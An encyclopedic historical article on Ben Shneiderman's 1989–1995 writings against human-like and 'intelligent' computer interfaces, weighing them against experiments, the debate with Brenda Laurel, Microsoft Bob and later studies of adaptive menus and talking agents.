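# Ben Shneiderman's early writings against intelligent machines and human-like interfaces, 1989–1995

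## Talking machines, software agents and direct manipulation around 1990

Ben Shneiderman is an American computer scientist who works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to make them easier to use. He was the founding director of the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory, from 1983 to 2000, and by 1989 he had also written a textbook, *Designing the User Interface*. In three short pieces published between 1989 and 1995, he argued that computers should not talk like people, that designers should stop calling them "intelligent", and that people do better with tools they control than with software that acts for them.

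Shneiderman came to this dispute as an experimenter. In 1986 he described the laboratory as a small group from computer science, psychology, library studies, business and education that ran empirical studies of people using computers (abstract in the University of Maryland's *Publications of Ben Shneiderman*, 2022).

Around 1990, many computer users still typed commands. Graphical interfaces, which let users point at pictures on the screen, were an old research idea, but according to Grudin's history *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction*, widely available machines had the memory and processing power for them only from the mid-1980s. So the successor to the typed command was still unsettled. Shneiderman wanted the screen to be a workplace full of things the user could handle, while others wanted the computer to be a partner the user could talk to.

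### Direct manipulation

Shneiderman's name for his approach was direct manipulation, and he set it out in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), an article in the magazine *Computer*. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, credit him with the term and quote a list of properties he had published in 1982. The list hardly changed afterwards. As Shneiderman put it in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, a paper he adapted from the third edition of his textbook, such an interface follows three principles:

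1. The objects and actions that matter to the user stay in view.
2. Physical actions, such as pointing or pressing a labelled button, replace typed commands with a complex syntax.
3. Each step is rapid, small and reversible, and its effect on the object shows at once.

He expected that with these principles, beginners would learn the basics by watching somebody else, occasional users would remember how the system worked, and error messages would become rare. People would also feel less anxious, because they could see whether an action was getting them closer to their goal and undo it if it was not.

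Deleting a file shows how direct manipulation differs from typing commands. In MS-DOS, the operating system of the IBM PC, the user types a delete command followed by the file's exact name. A misspelling produces an error message or, if it matches another file's name, deletes that file. If the command works, the screen shows only a new prompt, so a careful user types a second command to list the directory and check. On an Apple Macintosh, the file appears as a small picture in a folder. The user drags it onto a picture of a trash can, and it disappears from the folder. To undo a mistake, the user can open the trash and drag the file out again.

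Now suppose the user tells a software assistant, "Get rid of the old draft of my letter to the bank." The software has to work out which file that is and whether "get rid of" means delete it or put it away somewhere, and then either act or ask. This saves work for someone who has forgotten the file's name, and saves more if forty files in a dozen folders fit the description. But the user now depends on the assistant's report to know what happened, and may not discover a wrong guess until they need the letter.

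Shneiderman had worked on almost exactly this problem. In 1986 he and Osamu Iseki described a program that applied direct manipulation to MS-DOS. Their reason, according to the abstract in the University of Maryland list, was that the basic software of personal computers still often relied on command languages.

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, then at the University of California, San Diego, tried to explain why dragging a file feels different from typing its name. They distinguished two metaphors for an interface. In a conversation, user and system exchange statements about a world that neither of them displays. In a "model world", the interface is itself the world the user acts on, and it changes in response. They gave the example of listing files. On most systems of the day, the command produced only names, and doing something to a name on the screen did nothing to the file. In a model world,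 the listing would present the files themselves, ready for the next operation.

They also described two gaps that users of any interface must cross. The "gulf of execution" lies between what a person wants and the form the system will accept, such as the exact syntax of the delete command. The "gulf of evaluation" lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know, which is why the careful MS-DOS user types that second command. An interface feels more direct when crossing these gulfs takes less mental effort.

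Hutchins and colleagues liked direct manipulation but thought it involved tradeoffs. They knew of no way to measure what a designer gives up for the feeling of directness, and they asked why such systems could sometimes be tedious to use. They also granted that language has a power of abstraction that pointing lacks. For example, one sentence can refer to all of the forty scattered files, while dragging them takes forty movements unless the designer has provided a way to select them together.

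### The computer as a partner

On this analysis, typing commands was already a stilted conversation, and one remedy was to make the computer better at conversation. A natural-language interface takes typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. *We can design better user interfaces* (Shneiderman, 1988) reviewed natural language as one of five main styles of interaction, along with menus, forms, command languages and direct manipulation. Some companies had the more ambitious idea of also giving the machine a face, a voice and a name.

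The best-known picture of a software agent came from Apple's 1987 video *Knowledge Navigator*, which runs about five and a half minutes. It shows a professor using a slim folding computer with a touch screen. He and a colleague at another university put together a simulation for a lecture (Dubberly, *Making Knowledge Navigator*, 2024). An on-screen assistant in a bow tie does research for him and nags him to return his mother's phone call (*The New York Times*, *A Software Secretary That Takes Charge*, 2008). The *South China Morning Post* article *Visionary ideas aid knowledge navigation* listed the rest of the morning's work: reviewing the schedule, contacting colleagues, retrieving data from remote databases, printing and fielding phone messages.

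Nothing shown in Apple's Knowledge Navigator film existed as a product. In *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* (Dubberly Design Office, 2007), Hugh Dubberly, the film's creative director, recounts that Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, wanted a vision of the future to close a keynote speech at Educom, a trade show for college computing. The team had about six weeks and about $60,000. They included a talking agent largely for the sake of the story, since without one the professor would have sat in silence, pointing at a screen. They assumed that viewers would take a computer that converses for science fiction. According to the same account, an earlier sketch of the device in Sculley's own book had two joysticks on a screen, with which the user would "drive" through libraries of knowledge, a design much closer to direct manipulation than to the film's talking agent.

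Dubberly calls these films marketing materials that visualised existing ideas rather than inventing new ones. Critics of *Knowledge Navigator* were therefore attacking an ambition, and user testing could not settle whether the bow-tied helper was any good. Alan Kay, a computer scientist who advised Apple, thought the ambition was the proper subject. According to the Dubberly Design Office, he said the main question was "is this the way we want to use technology?" rather than whether the technology was probable, and Shneiderman was asking much the same question.

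The film still had a large effect. Apple made half a dozen or more sequels, and other companies followed. Bill Curtis, the editor who introduced Shneiderman's January 1993 article, said that one could hardly go to a computer conference without seeing a videotape of a futuristic talking machine. In 1994 Steve Steinberg wrote in *Wired* magazine, in a passage preserved by Elon University, that the idea of intelligent agents had last peaked after Apple's video. He thought it was a dangerous idea to promote. Database companies had found in the 1980s that advertising a "natural-language interface" led customers to expect too much, and he predicted worse disappointment with agents.

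Several of those tapes came from Hewlett-Packard. In *Inside H-P's High-Powered Think Tank*, Buderi reported that a team of its engineers was about to show a six-minute tape at a conference on human-computer interaction in Austin, Texas, to present a project built around teams of machines and people. Shneiderman objected to a later film, which he described as Hewlett-Packard's "1990 video on future computing", because it referred to agents by first names such as Sue or Bill. He probably meant the confusingly titled *1992*. The references attached to *SYNERGIES*, a later Hewlett-Packard film, give the film's date as 1990, while *HCI Vision Videos* (2008), an online collection of such films, gives 1989 and a running time of nine minutes and twenty seconds.

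Products already on sale did much less. In the 1980s some carmakers sold models with a voice that told the driver a door was open. Shneiderman lists talking cars, bank terminals, postal service stations and computer-assisted instruction as failed examples of human-like computers, and elsewhere he adds vending machines. He gives no models, dates or sales figures. His list is the judgment of someone who followed the industry closely, but readers cannot tell from it whether customers disliked the human manner, the quality of the speech or the price.

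*What's an Agent, Anyway?*, an essay on software agents, calls the Macintosh program At Your Service "pretty trivial". The program's publisher, Bright Star, promised a "human" personality in the form of Phil, a personal assistant who talked, listened and worked for his owner. (Apple's bow-tied helper was also called Phil, as Willison (2024) notes in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video*.) In practice, according to the essay, the program spoke a greeting when the computer started, announced e-mail and preset events, told the user to rest from typing every few minutes and included a screen saver.

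### Presentation, adaptation and delegation

Phil of At Your Service had a human manner and did almost nothing on his own initiative. The Phil in Apple's film also had a human manner, but he knew about his user's life and carried out work for him. A designer can supply any of these qualities without the others, though people on both sides of the dispute often treated them as if they went together.

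An **anthropomorphic interface** presents the computer as a person, by saying "I", by speaking or by showing a face or character. The talking car was purely anthropomorphic, since it spoke to drivers but did not learn about them or do anything for them. Microsoft's Bob, a later program, also took this approach, with cartoon characters as on-screen partners.

An **adaptive interface** changes itself according to what it infers about the user, and does not need a human-like character. Shneiderman recognised this as a separate variant. He cited proposals for software that would notice a user choosing from menus more quickly, take this as a sign of skill and bring up advanced options. He and Jeffrey Mitchell had tested a simple form of adaptation in a 1989 experiment (abstract in the University of Maryland list), in which 63 people carried out 24 tasks with menus. For half of the tasks the menu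 stayed in a fixed order, and for the other half it kept moving the most frequently chosen items to the top. People who began with the shifting menu were significantly slower on those first tasks than people who began with the fixed one. In the second half the type of menu made no difference to performance, yet 81 per cent preferred the fixed order. Mitchell and Shneiderman called the comparison exploratory, and it tested only one crude rule for rearranging a menu, but it is evidence about the effect of adaptation alone because the interface had no talking character.

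An **agent** is software that acts for its user with some independence, often from a loosely stated goal. Lanier's hostile essay *Agents of Alienation* said promoters wanted programs that would get to know you by "hanging out with you" and then sort through the flood of online information for you, perhaps to deliver a custom morning newspaper. Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, preferred the image of a servant and titled his 1994 column on the subject "Less Is More: Interface Agents as Digital Butlers".

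A few working systems combined these approaches. Allen Cypher's EAGER, from 1991, monitored users' actions in HyperCard, Apple's program for making linked cards of text and pictures. When it detected two similar sequences of actions, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to carry out the remaining repetitions. Cypher tested it with seven users on two specific tasks. Shneiderman found the test encouraging but added that the approach had proved hard to generalise.

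Some people who worked on agents explicitly distinguished what a program does from how it is portrayed. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson used "adaptive functionality" for what a program can do and "agent metaphor" for its portrayal as a living being. His first example of the metaphor was the bow-tied figure. Pattie Maes, who built agents at the Media Lab and later debated Shneiderman in public, told Edge that personification and agency were "orthogonal issues" and that most of her laboratory's agents had no character.

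If she was right, evidence on one point does not carry over to another. Customers' dislike of a talking car is a reason to doubt talking cars, but it has little bearing on whether people would let silent software filter their mail. An objection to unpredictable software, however, applies whether or not the software has a face.

### The three pieces

Shneiderman's "A Nonanthropomorphic Style Guide: Overcoming the Humpty Dumpty Syndrome" dates from 1989 and deals with human-like presentation. Some catalogues give the year as 1993 because they record the reprint in *Sparks of Innovation in Human-Computer Interaction*. One such entry lists only page 331, so the piece may be very short, or the cataloguer may have noted only where it starts. In the abstract of his 1989 paper for the IFIP World Computer Congress, an international computing conference, Shneiderman also dismisses the fantasy of intelligent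 interfaces as a poor starting point for design.

He made that argument more fully in "Beyond Intelligent Machines: Just Do It!" (*IEEE Software*, January 1993, pp. 100–103). The article offered the magazine's readers, mostly software professionals, alternatives from the Maryland laboratory, including dynamic queries, in which users search a database by moving sliders. In his introduction, Curtis called Shneiderman "the most forceful voice against anthropomorphic interfaces" of the past decade.

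"Looking for the Bright Side of User Interface Agents" is about delegation. It appeared two years later, in January 1995, on pages 13 to 15 of *interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

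## The 1989 style guide and the dispute over human-like interfaces

Shneiderman published the earliest of the three pieces, "A Nonanthropomorphic Style Guide", in *The Computing Teacher*, a magazine for educators. It covers how to write software and teaching materials without treating computers as people. The subtitle, "Overcoming the Humpty Dumpty Syndrome", probably alludes to Humpty Dumpty in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that a word means just what he chooses it to mean. If so, the syndrome would be the habit of saying that a computer "knows" or "thinks" and assuming that everyone will understand the speaker's harmless technical meaning.

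Copies of the guide are hard to find. Its background is clearer from an earlier paper, "System Message Guidelines", which Shneiderman drafted in January 1981 for a workshop in Atlanta. Badre (1991) later published it in *A Workshop on the Gathering of Information for Problem Formulation*. Shneiderman started from the state of mind of somebody who has just made a mistake. This person probably feels confused, inadequate and anxious, and a message that condemns them makes another mistake more likely. He therefore wanted messages to identify the problem, explain how to fix it and leave the user in charge. These are three of his rewordings from 1981:

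| Message in use | Shneiderman's replacement |
|---|---|
| "SYNTAX ERROR" | "Unmatched left parenthesis" |
| "UNDEFINED LABELS" | "Define statement labels before use" |
| "ENTER DATA" | "READY FOR COMMAND", or just "READY" |

The last pair is the closest to the idea of a nonanthropomorphic style. "ENTER DATA" is an order from the machine, while "READY" lets the user decide what to do next.

In 1981, Shneiderman did not mind a program that referred to itself. He praised SCORPIO, the Library of Congress's search system, for never blaming the user. When a command failed, SCORPIO displayed a message that it "could not interpret" part of it, and Shneiderman called the system's usual prompt "properly subservient". By 1989 he wanted more than politeness from an interface. In the abstract of his congress paper that year, listed in the *Technical Reports Archive* of HCIL, the Maryland laboratory,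 he wrote of mounting evidence that users much preferred interfaces that gave them "a sense of mastery and control".

If a spelling program displays "I found three mistakes in your essay," a child may picture a reader who has understood the essay and judged it. The message "Three words are not in the dictionary" describes what the program did and leaves the child to decide whether the words are wrong, since one of them might be her surname.

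### An experiment with a computer called CARL

Shneiderman admitted in 1981 that his advice rested on experience and subjective evaluation, and he asked for controlled experiments. Quintanar, Crowell and colleagues published a relevant one in *Human-computer interaction* (1982). They had 26 undergraduates study a textbook chapter on psychotherapy and take a quiz on a university computer. The experimenters gave the students only 17 minutes to prepare so that they would do badly. After the quiz, the students could study for up to an hour before taking a second one.

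Some students, chosen at random, worked with a computer that introduced itself as CARL. It used their first names, called itself "I", varied its phrasing and asked them to "ring my doorbell" by pressing Enter. It also told them that the terminal was just a dumb machine, "unlike you and me". The other students worked with the "Mechanical Teaching-Aid", which assigned each a number, accepted only a 1 for "yes", and then displayed "AFFIRMATION REGISTERED".

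Students rated CARL as more human but less honest. They also held it more responsible for their quiz results, although the difference was marginal and both groups held themselves more responsible than the computer. Yet the students who worked with CARL scored higher on both quizzes and spent longer thinking about each question. The two groups enjoyed the session about equally.

The lower rating for honesty fits Shneiderman's case, but the quiz scores count against it. The two versions also differed in so many ways that nobody can tell what effect the word "I" had. Shneiderman wanted messages to be courteous, so the cold version did not represent his advice well. A third group, given polite, plain messages from a program that did not present itself as a person, would have tested that advice much better. Quintanar and colleagues called the study preliminary.

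### Laurel's defence of characters

In 1992 CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, held a debate on human-like interfaces, which appears in its proceedings as *Anthropomorphism* (Don, Brennan and colleagues, 1992). Abbe Don hosted, and the speakers were Shneiderman, Susan Brennan and Brenda Laurel, a designer who applied ideas from the theatre to computers. Laurel's talk was titled *In Defense of Anthropomorphism* (1992).

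Her main argument was that a well-made character can help a newcomer predict what a program will do, and prediction was also Shneiderman's own test of a good interface. Everyone has already practised predicting characters, through stories and meeting strangers. They notice a few outward traits, infer what the character is like inside and predict what it will do next. If they are wrong, they revise the inference.

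This depends on the character fitting the program. A user who sees a brisk, competent secretary will expect it to notice when two appointments clash. If the software cannot compare appointments, the character makes the user's predictions worse. Laurel knew this fit mattered, since she described character design as the art of matching outward traits to inner ones. But a face can raise expectations regardless of what the software can do. Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao (2002), in *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm*, describe an experiment by King and Ohya in which people rated a three-dimensional human figure with blinking eyes as more intelligent than any other figure, including the same kind of figure without the blink.

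According to Laurel, Shneiderman worried that children would not know that computer agents were characters. She replied that children know perfectly well that Cinderella, Wile E. Coyote and Super Mario are characters. She was more concerned that few adults realised that the television newsman Ted Koppel was a character too.

It is a good reply to the worry as she put it, but a child can know that a cartoon tutor is made up and still believe that the program understands her work. Super Mario does not raise this problem because he does not grade schoolwork. In a 1987 dissertation on 26 fourth-graders, Roessler found that the children viewed computers realistically and avoided treating them as people, which supports Laurel. However, they generally exaggerated the computers' ability to teach, and they had strong emotional experiences while running simple drill programs. If such programs can have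 these effects, removing the word "I" from the screen may do little to prevent them.

Laurel also thought Shneiderman was generalising from the tool-like programs he worked on. Confining computers to spreadsheets and word processors, she said, would be like confining the printing press to Latin Bibles. She warned against pat ethical rules about representation, citing a games company that refused to consider "Hansel and Gretel" for a children's product because it had a rule against representing death. The company had made its fortune from games in which children killed millions of faceless enemies, mostly through direct manipulation.

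She was right about games and stories, where a ban on characters would make little sense. This limits Shneiderman's argument but doesn't refute it for software such as spreadsheets. Educational software is harder to judge because it often tells a story and also assesses the child.

### Nass and Reeves on politeness to computers

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, of Stanford University, took classic experiments on how people treat one another and replaced one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, people completed a simple survey on a computer and then evaluated the experience. Those who gave their evaluation on the same computer were more positive than those who used a different one, just as people are more tactful about somebody to their face. *Putting Personality in Your PC* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported that people considered computers with female voices better teachers about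 love and relationships, and found male voices more credible on technical subjects.

Nearly all the participants denied that they would do such a thing. Reeves said they typically protested that they were not stupid and knew it was only a machine.

Nass concluded that designers might as well make use of people's social skills. He thought even a plain menu could seem rude, because it "just sits there", and he said a person who did that in a conversation would eventually get punched. If people react socially to any computer, avoiding the word "I" achieves little, and designers should study manners instead.

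But the same results are a reason for restraint. People who deny that a friendly voice influences them are less likely to try to discount it than people who realise that it does. If a male voice makes technical advice more credible, a company can gain trust by choosing that voice, without improving the advice. The Los Angeles Times reported similar fears among media researchers, who warned that others could manipulate people's suspension of disbelief in dangerous ways.

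The findings fit less well with a simple version of Shneiderman's worry, that human-like wording does harm by giving people false beliefs about computers. Nass and Reeves's participants had the right belief about the machine but were still polite to it. Correcting people's beliefs may therefore not be enough to change their behavior.

### Microsoft Bob

In early 1995 Microsoft began selling Bob, a product based on this theory. It contained eight programs for household tasks such as letters, bills and appointments. Instead of the usual desktop, users saw a cartoon living room and opened a program by clicking on an object such as the calendar or the chequebook. One of 14 animated characters gave advice, and there was no manual.

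Winograd explains in *Microsoft Bob* that the designers matched even the wording of messages to the character. If a user was about to quit without saving, Hopper the bunny might say "I think you might want to save this file", while Ruby the parrot would say "Hey! You forgot to save that." Shneiderman's 1981 guidelines would favour something like "This letter has changed since you last saved it", which states the problem without offering an opinion or blaming the user.

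Microsoft did test its characters. It drew up personality profiles of about 100 testers and developed characters to match, because Nass and Reeves held that people like others who resemble them. One character, Hopper, whom the Microsoft team unanimously hated, was very popular with a group of older men who felt insecure about computers. Focus groups disliked another character until Nass and Reeves pointed out that he had his back to the user, which was rude. The results improved after the designers turned him around.

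Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, promised that the social interface would make computers "really predictable", a quality Shneiderman thought human-like interfaces lacked. Don Norman, who had helped write the 1985 analysis of direct manipulation and by then worked at Apple, was unconvinced, saying, "A computer is a computer."

Bob did not last long. Trower (2010) ran Microsoft's first interface design team and had warned Gates about Bob's faults. In *Bob and Beyond*, he writes that many users found the program childish and condescending, and that even those who found it useful did not want to admit they needed it. Bob was only a thin layer on top of Windows. When users needed a function that Bob lacked, they ended up in ordinary Windows without their guide, and some could not find their way back. Trower adds that many people liked Bob, though not the majority.

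The childish characters are a fault of human-like design, or at least of Bob's. But Bob also gave users no way to return to it from Windows, a flaw that could have ruined a program without characters. Bob's failure is therefore weaker evidence against human-like interfaces than it looks, and Trower still considers the idea behind Bob sound.

Trower makes a similar case about the Office Assistant, which Microsoft built from Bob's code and included in Office 97. Its best-known character was the paperclip that users called Clippy. The assistant appeared uninvited and often danced when the user saved a file. One character, which looked like Einstein, sneezed when the user asked it to leave. Trower points out that this was rude by Nass and Reeves's own rules, and he thinks Microsoft had created "social misfits". He may well be right, but anyone can explain a failed character this way afterwards.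 His explanation would be more convincing if Microsoft had later made a well-mannered character that people wanted to keep.

### Later experiments on faces and voices

Controlled comparisons avoid some of these problems because the experimenter can keep the rest of the program the same. Murano summarised three of his own in *Why Anthropomorphic User Interface Feedback Can Be Effective and Preferred by Users* (2005). Every participant in each comparison used both a human-like and a plain version of the feedback.

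| Task | Participants | Human-like version | Plain version | Better performance | Preference out of 9, human-like / plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouncing English | 18 Italian speakers | Video of a tutor | Diagrams and text | Video | 8.17 / 7.11 |
| Using UNIX commands | 55 beginners | Video of a person speaking the command | Text | Video | 7.53 / 6.35 |
| Walking to an unfamiliar place | 53 people | Video of a person giving directions | Map with text | Map | 6.42 / 6.74 |

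These results count against any general claim that people dislike a human manner or do worse with it. Even in the third experiment, where the map worked better, the video was nearly as popular. But Murano compared speech and video with text and pictures, so the human presence was not the only difference. For example, a learner can imitate a vowel more easily after hearing a tutor say it than after seeing a diagram of a tongue. A video of a tutor is also a recording of a real person, whereas Shneiderman objected to presenting the computer as a person.

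Catrambone and colleagues varied whether an on-screen assistant looked lifelike or like a simple icon, and whether people used it to carry out procedures or to give opinions. The task strongly influenced how people saw the assistant, but its appearance made little difference. The researchers also describe a study by Walker, Sproull and Subramani, in which people who answered a questionnaire from a talking face took longer, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments than people who answered it as text. CARL's students had also taken longer and done better. A human manner may make people try harder, which would be useful in a lesson but unwelcome in a routine task such as printing a letter.

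All these experiments used programs with a narrow range of responses, so their results are a poor guide to how much people will trust or become attached to a chatbot that can talk about almost anything.

### The claim that consumers reject human-like products

Shneiderman continued to cite market failures as evidence in *Ben Shneiderman on "Her"* (2014), a review of a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system. He wrote that consumers had consistently rejected human-like technologies for half a century. His examples included Tillie the Teller, Postal Buddy, Clippy and Ananova, an animated host on the web. He said that designers kept producing new versions and that these "will also disappear".

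The colleague who published the review on his blog doubted the prediction. He pointed out that Apple had not withdrawn Siri, its voice assistant, and that United Airlines' website had been running an assistant called "Ask Alex" for at least a year and a half. The mass use of chatbots has since proved the prediction wrong.

People may use chatbots because the answers are helpful rather than because the chatbots say "I", and they may put up with that manner or hardly notice it.

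## The 1993 article against "intelligent machines"

In "Beyond Intelligent Machines: Just Do It!", Shneiderman objected to the word "intelligent" and to much of the software that companies sold under that name. Shneiderman began with four things that a predictable and controllable interface lets people do:

- know what is possible and what each action will do
- repeat a sequence of actions that worked
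- recover easily from mistakes
- change the interface to suit themselves

He wrote that intelligent machines offer less of each of these, and that people often don't know what such a machine will do next. A designer can check each item without deciding whether the machine is intelligent. A modern chatbot, for example, does badly on repetition because it may answer the same question differently the second time. It does better on the last item, since a user can tell it to write shorter answers.

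### Four objections to the label

The label itself worried Shneiderman more, because he thought the words people choose for a technology shape how researchers, designers, politicians and the press think. He gave four reasons for not calling computers intelligent. Only one, the loss of predictability and control, depends on how the machine behaves, so dropping the label would not make a program easier to predict.

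Shneiderman thought the label "intelligent" limited designers' imagination. Someone who sets out to build an intelligent machine will probably copy something people already do, such as a butler's work, whereas hypertext, information visualisation and virtual reality let people do things that nobody had done before. He compared dropping the word to avoiding terms that assume a person's sex, which most people had learned to do.

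A researcher could test this claim about designers by giving two teams the same problem under different names. Shneiderman offered no such test, and his later remarks suggest that thinking of computers as tools can be limiting too. In a *Forbes* interview, *Banks that chat and other irrelevancies* (Shook, 1998), he called the match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, "nothing more than great entertainment". He also said that people do not need a computer that can diagnose illness as well as the best physician, but patients in a town without a good doctor might need one.

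More evidence supports the objection about predictability and control. Shneiderman wrote that usability studies at Maryland showed that people want feelings of mastery and competence, though he did not say which studies. He may have meant Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), *Dynamic versus static menus*, an experiment in which most participants preferred menus that stayed in a fixed order.

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) reported a similar result with 27 students. The top four items of each menu either stayed fixed, changed automatically with use, or changed only when the student moved them. Students were significantly faster with the fixed menu than with the automatic one, and most preferred the menu they arranged themselves. However, the experimenters had filled the top of the fixed menu with the four items the task would require most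 often, which a real designer would have to guess.

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) studied separately whether people can foresee what adaptive software will do and whether its predictions are correct. Twenty-three volunteers looked for buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar displayed copies of eight buttons that they might need next. In some rounds it showed the eight most recently used buttons, and in others the buttons changed at random. Most people worked out the first rule. The experimenters also set the toolbar to contain the right button either 50 or 70 per cent of the time.

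Making the toolbar predictable raised people's sense of control from 3.73 to 4.73 on a seven-point scale, but it did not make them significantly faster. Making it more accurate raised their sense of control almost as much, from 3.80 to 4.66, and cut the average time for a set of tasks from 197 seconds to 177. So Shneiderman was right that predictability affects how people feel about software, but people also feel in control when the software is usually right. A wrong guess did little harm in this experiment because every button also stayed in its usual place, but it would do more harm in a program that deletes files.

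Some AI researchers have replied that ordinary software is unpredictable too. Few people who insert a picture into a Word document can say exactly where it will land. On this view, complicated programs need to behave reasonably, even if nobody can predict exactly what they will do, and a program that learns about its user may become easier to predict. This is a good argument against using predictability as the only test, but the ability to recover from mistakes still matters. Users can immediately see and undo a misplaced picture, but not a letter that an assistant has misfiled without notifying them.

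Shneiderman also feared that if designers convinced people that computers were intelligent, those people would feel less responsible for failures. As evidence he cited newspaper headlines he had collected, including "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry" and "IRS Computers Err on Refund Reports". Neither headline calls the computer intelligent, so journalists evidently could blame machines without using the word. The idea of machine intelligence may still make such blame easier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, nobody sensibly blames a gun, but talk of thinking machines makes blaming a computer "just plausible enough to tempt us".

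Batya Friedman, a computer scientist at Colby College, studied whether people mean it when they blame a computer. In *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students about two imaginary errors. In one, a computer system gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a system rejected a qualified job applicant. On average, 21 per cent of the students consistently blamed the computer. Seventy-nine per cent said computers can make decisions, and 45 per cent said computers can have intentions.

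The students' reasons make the result less alarming. When they blamed the computer, they almost always pointed to its part in the events that led to the harm, but when they blamed people, they mostly said that somebody had failed to meet a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. Some of them may therefore have blamed the computer only as people blame ice for a fall. A student could also blame both the machine and its designer. Friedman and Millett did not test Shneiderman's claim about the label, because they did not compare a computer called "intelligent" with the same computer under a plainer name. They still thought designers should make clear that a person, not the computer, is responsible for the consequences.

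Shneiderman's last objection is philosophical. He wrote that machines are not people and can never become people, and that to him computers had "no more intelligence than a wooden pencil". He added that people who confuse how they treat machines with how they treat people may end up treating people like machines.

The comparison with a pencil does not follow from the claim that machines are not people. A dog is not a person either, but it is more intelligent than a pencil. When Shneiderman repeated the comparison to *Forbes*, he said that no computer could experience human emotions and pain, so he seems to have counted feeling as part of intelligence. By that definition, winning at chess does not make a computer intelligent. If intelligence means the ability to solve difficult problems, the comparison was already wrong in 1993. An experiment cannot decide which definition to use, but psychologists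 could test his warning about how people treat each other, for which he gave no evidence.

### Five failures and Mumford's animism

Shneiderman then turned to history and listed five approaches that he thought had failed.

| Approach | His complaint | What he thought worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language interaction | Clumsy and slow; Lotus HAL, which took English commands for a spreadsheet, had disappeared | Pointing at fast, high-resolution colour displays |
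| Speech | Talking cars and vending machines had not flourished | Choosing from menus with a mouse |
| Adaptive interfaces | People worry about what will change next | Settings that people control, as with cruise control |
| "Intelligent" teaching programs | They only delayed the point at which students felt like victims of the machine | Learning environments that students control |
| Robots with human hands and faces | They did well in Hollywood but not in Detroit | Manufacturing systems whose behaviour supervisors specify |

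Shneiderman asked whether anyone could point to successful studies or commercial products that used adaptive interfaces. Greenberg and Witten (1984) had already published a partial answer in *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*. They built a telephone directory whose menus gave a shorter path to the names a person looked up most often, and people found names faster with it than with fixed menus. Greenberg and Witten admitted that their example was highly constrained. It also adapted to people's habits, whereas Shneiderman had asked about software that recognises their level of expertise.

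His account of speech left out an important result from his own laboratory. He wrote that recent studies suggested speaking to a computer interferes with short-term memory more than using a mouse does. He probably meant an experiment that Karl, Pettey and Shneiderman (1992) had described six months earlier in *Speech-Activated versus Mouse-Activated Commands for Word Processing Applications*. Sixteen professionals edited documents and gave commands such as "copy" and "italic", once by voice and once with the mouse. In one task they had to remember short descriptions while moving down a page. On their first attempt, people using voice forgot 28 of 120 descriptions, while people using the mouse forgot 13.

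But across the four tasks, people using voice commands were about 19 per cent faster. They also preferred voice, rating it 7.6 out of 9 against 4.8 for the mouse. Karl and colleagues concluded that professionals might find speech helpful in everyday word processing. In the January article, Shneiderman mentioned only the memory problem and wrote that voice recognition did not seem viable for widespread use in offices. There were other reasons for doubt. Each person had to train the system to recognise their voice, it failed to recognise about 6 per cent of commands, and one participant thought a corridor full of people talking to their word processors would be "nerve-racking".

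Shneiderman blamed the five failures on an "ancient and primitive fantasy". He thought most new technologies pass through a childlike, animistic phase in which they imitate living things. He took this idea from *Technics and Civilization* (1934) by Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, who wrote that the least effective kind of machine was the "realistic mechanical imitation of a man or another animal". Mumford called a section of the book "The Obstacle of Animism", and in *Forbes* Shneiderman applied the phrase to artificial intelligence in general. His example there was the eighteenth-century automata that played music and drew pictures, which he said fascinated royalty and then became museum pieces.

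Mumford's idea fits some of the five failures better than others. A robot with five fingers and a face is like an early flying machine with flapping wings, since its designer copied an animal's body when another shape might work better. But a menu that moves popular items to the top does not imitate anything alive, and software accepts English for the practical reason that its users already know it.

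Products can also fail because they came too early, so a list of failed products does not show that the idea behind them was bad. Xerox's Star, an early computer with windows and icons, and the first versions of Microsoft Windows did poorly, but their failure did not discredit graphical interfaces.

### Treemaps and the Dynamic HomeFinder

Shneiderman devoted much of the rest of the article to alternatives from his laboratory. One was the treemap, which fills the screen with rectangles, one for each item in a hierarchy such as the files in a set of folders. In TreeViz, a Macintosh program by Brian Johnson, the area of a rectangle could represent a file's size and its colour the type of file. One screen could hold two to three thousand items. According to Shneiderman, people who tried TreeViz could see all their files at once, so they usually discovered duplicate, misplaced or useless ones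 and then decided for themselves what to do about them.

The other was the dynamic query, which lets people search by moving sliders. Christopher Williamson's Dynamic HomeFinder showed homes around Washington as points of light on a map, which appeared and disappeared as people moved the sliders. Williamson and Shneiderman explained it in their 1992 paper *The Dynamic HomeFinder* using an imaginary professor, Dr. Jones, who has just taken a job at the University of Maryland.

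Dr. Jones drags a marker to her new workplace. She wants to cycle to work, so she sets a slider to five miles, and the points for homes farther away disappear. She asks for houses with at least four bedrooms and lowers the maximum price to $140,000. Too few homes remain, so she raises the maximum to $220,000, and many of the points come back. She also learns from this what houses cost in the area. She cannot make a syntax error, because every position of a slider is a valid search.

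Williamson and Shneiderman tested the HomeFinder with 18 psychology students and 944 imaginary homes. The students also used paper lists and Q&A, a database program from Symantec that accepted questions in English. Every student tried all three methods, with a limit of four minutes per task. The experimenters left out the distance markers because the other methods had nothing equivalent. The average times, in seconds, were as follows:

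| Typical task | HomeFinder | Q&A | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the price of the cheapest apartment | 46.3 | 93.0 | 30.6 |
| Find the neighbourhood with the most expensive houses | 72.5 | 92.8 | 98.4 |
| Find the cheapest house that meets several conditions | 57.6 | 144.8 | 125.1 |
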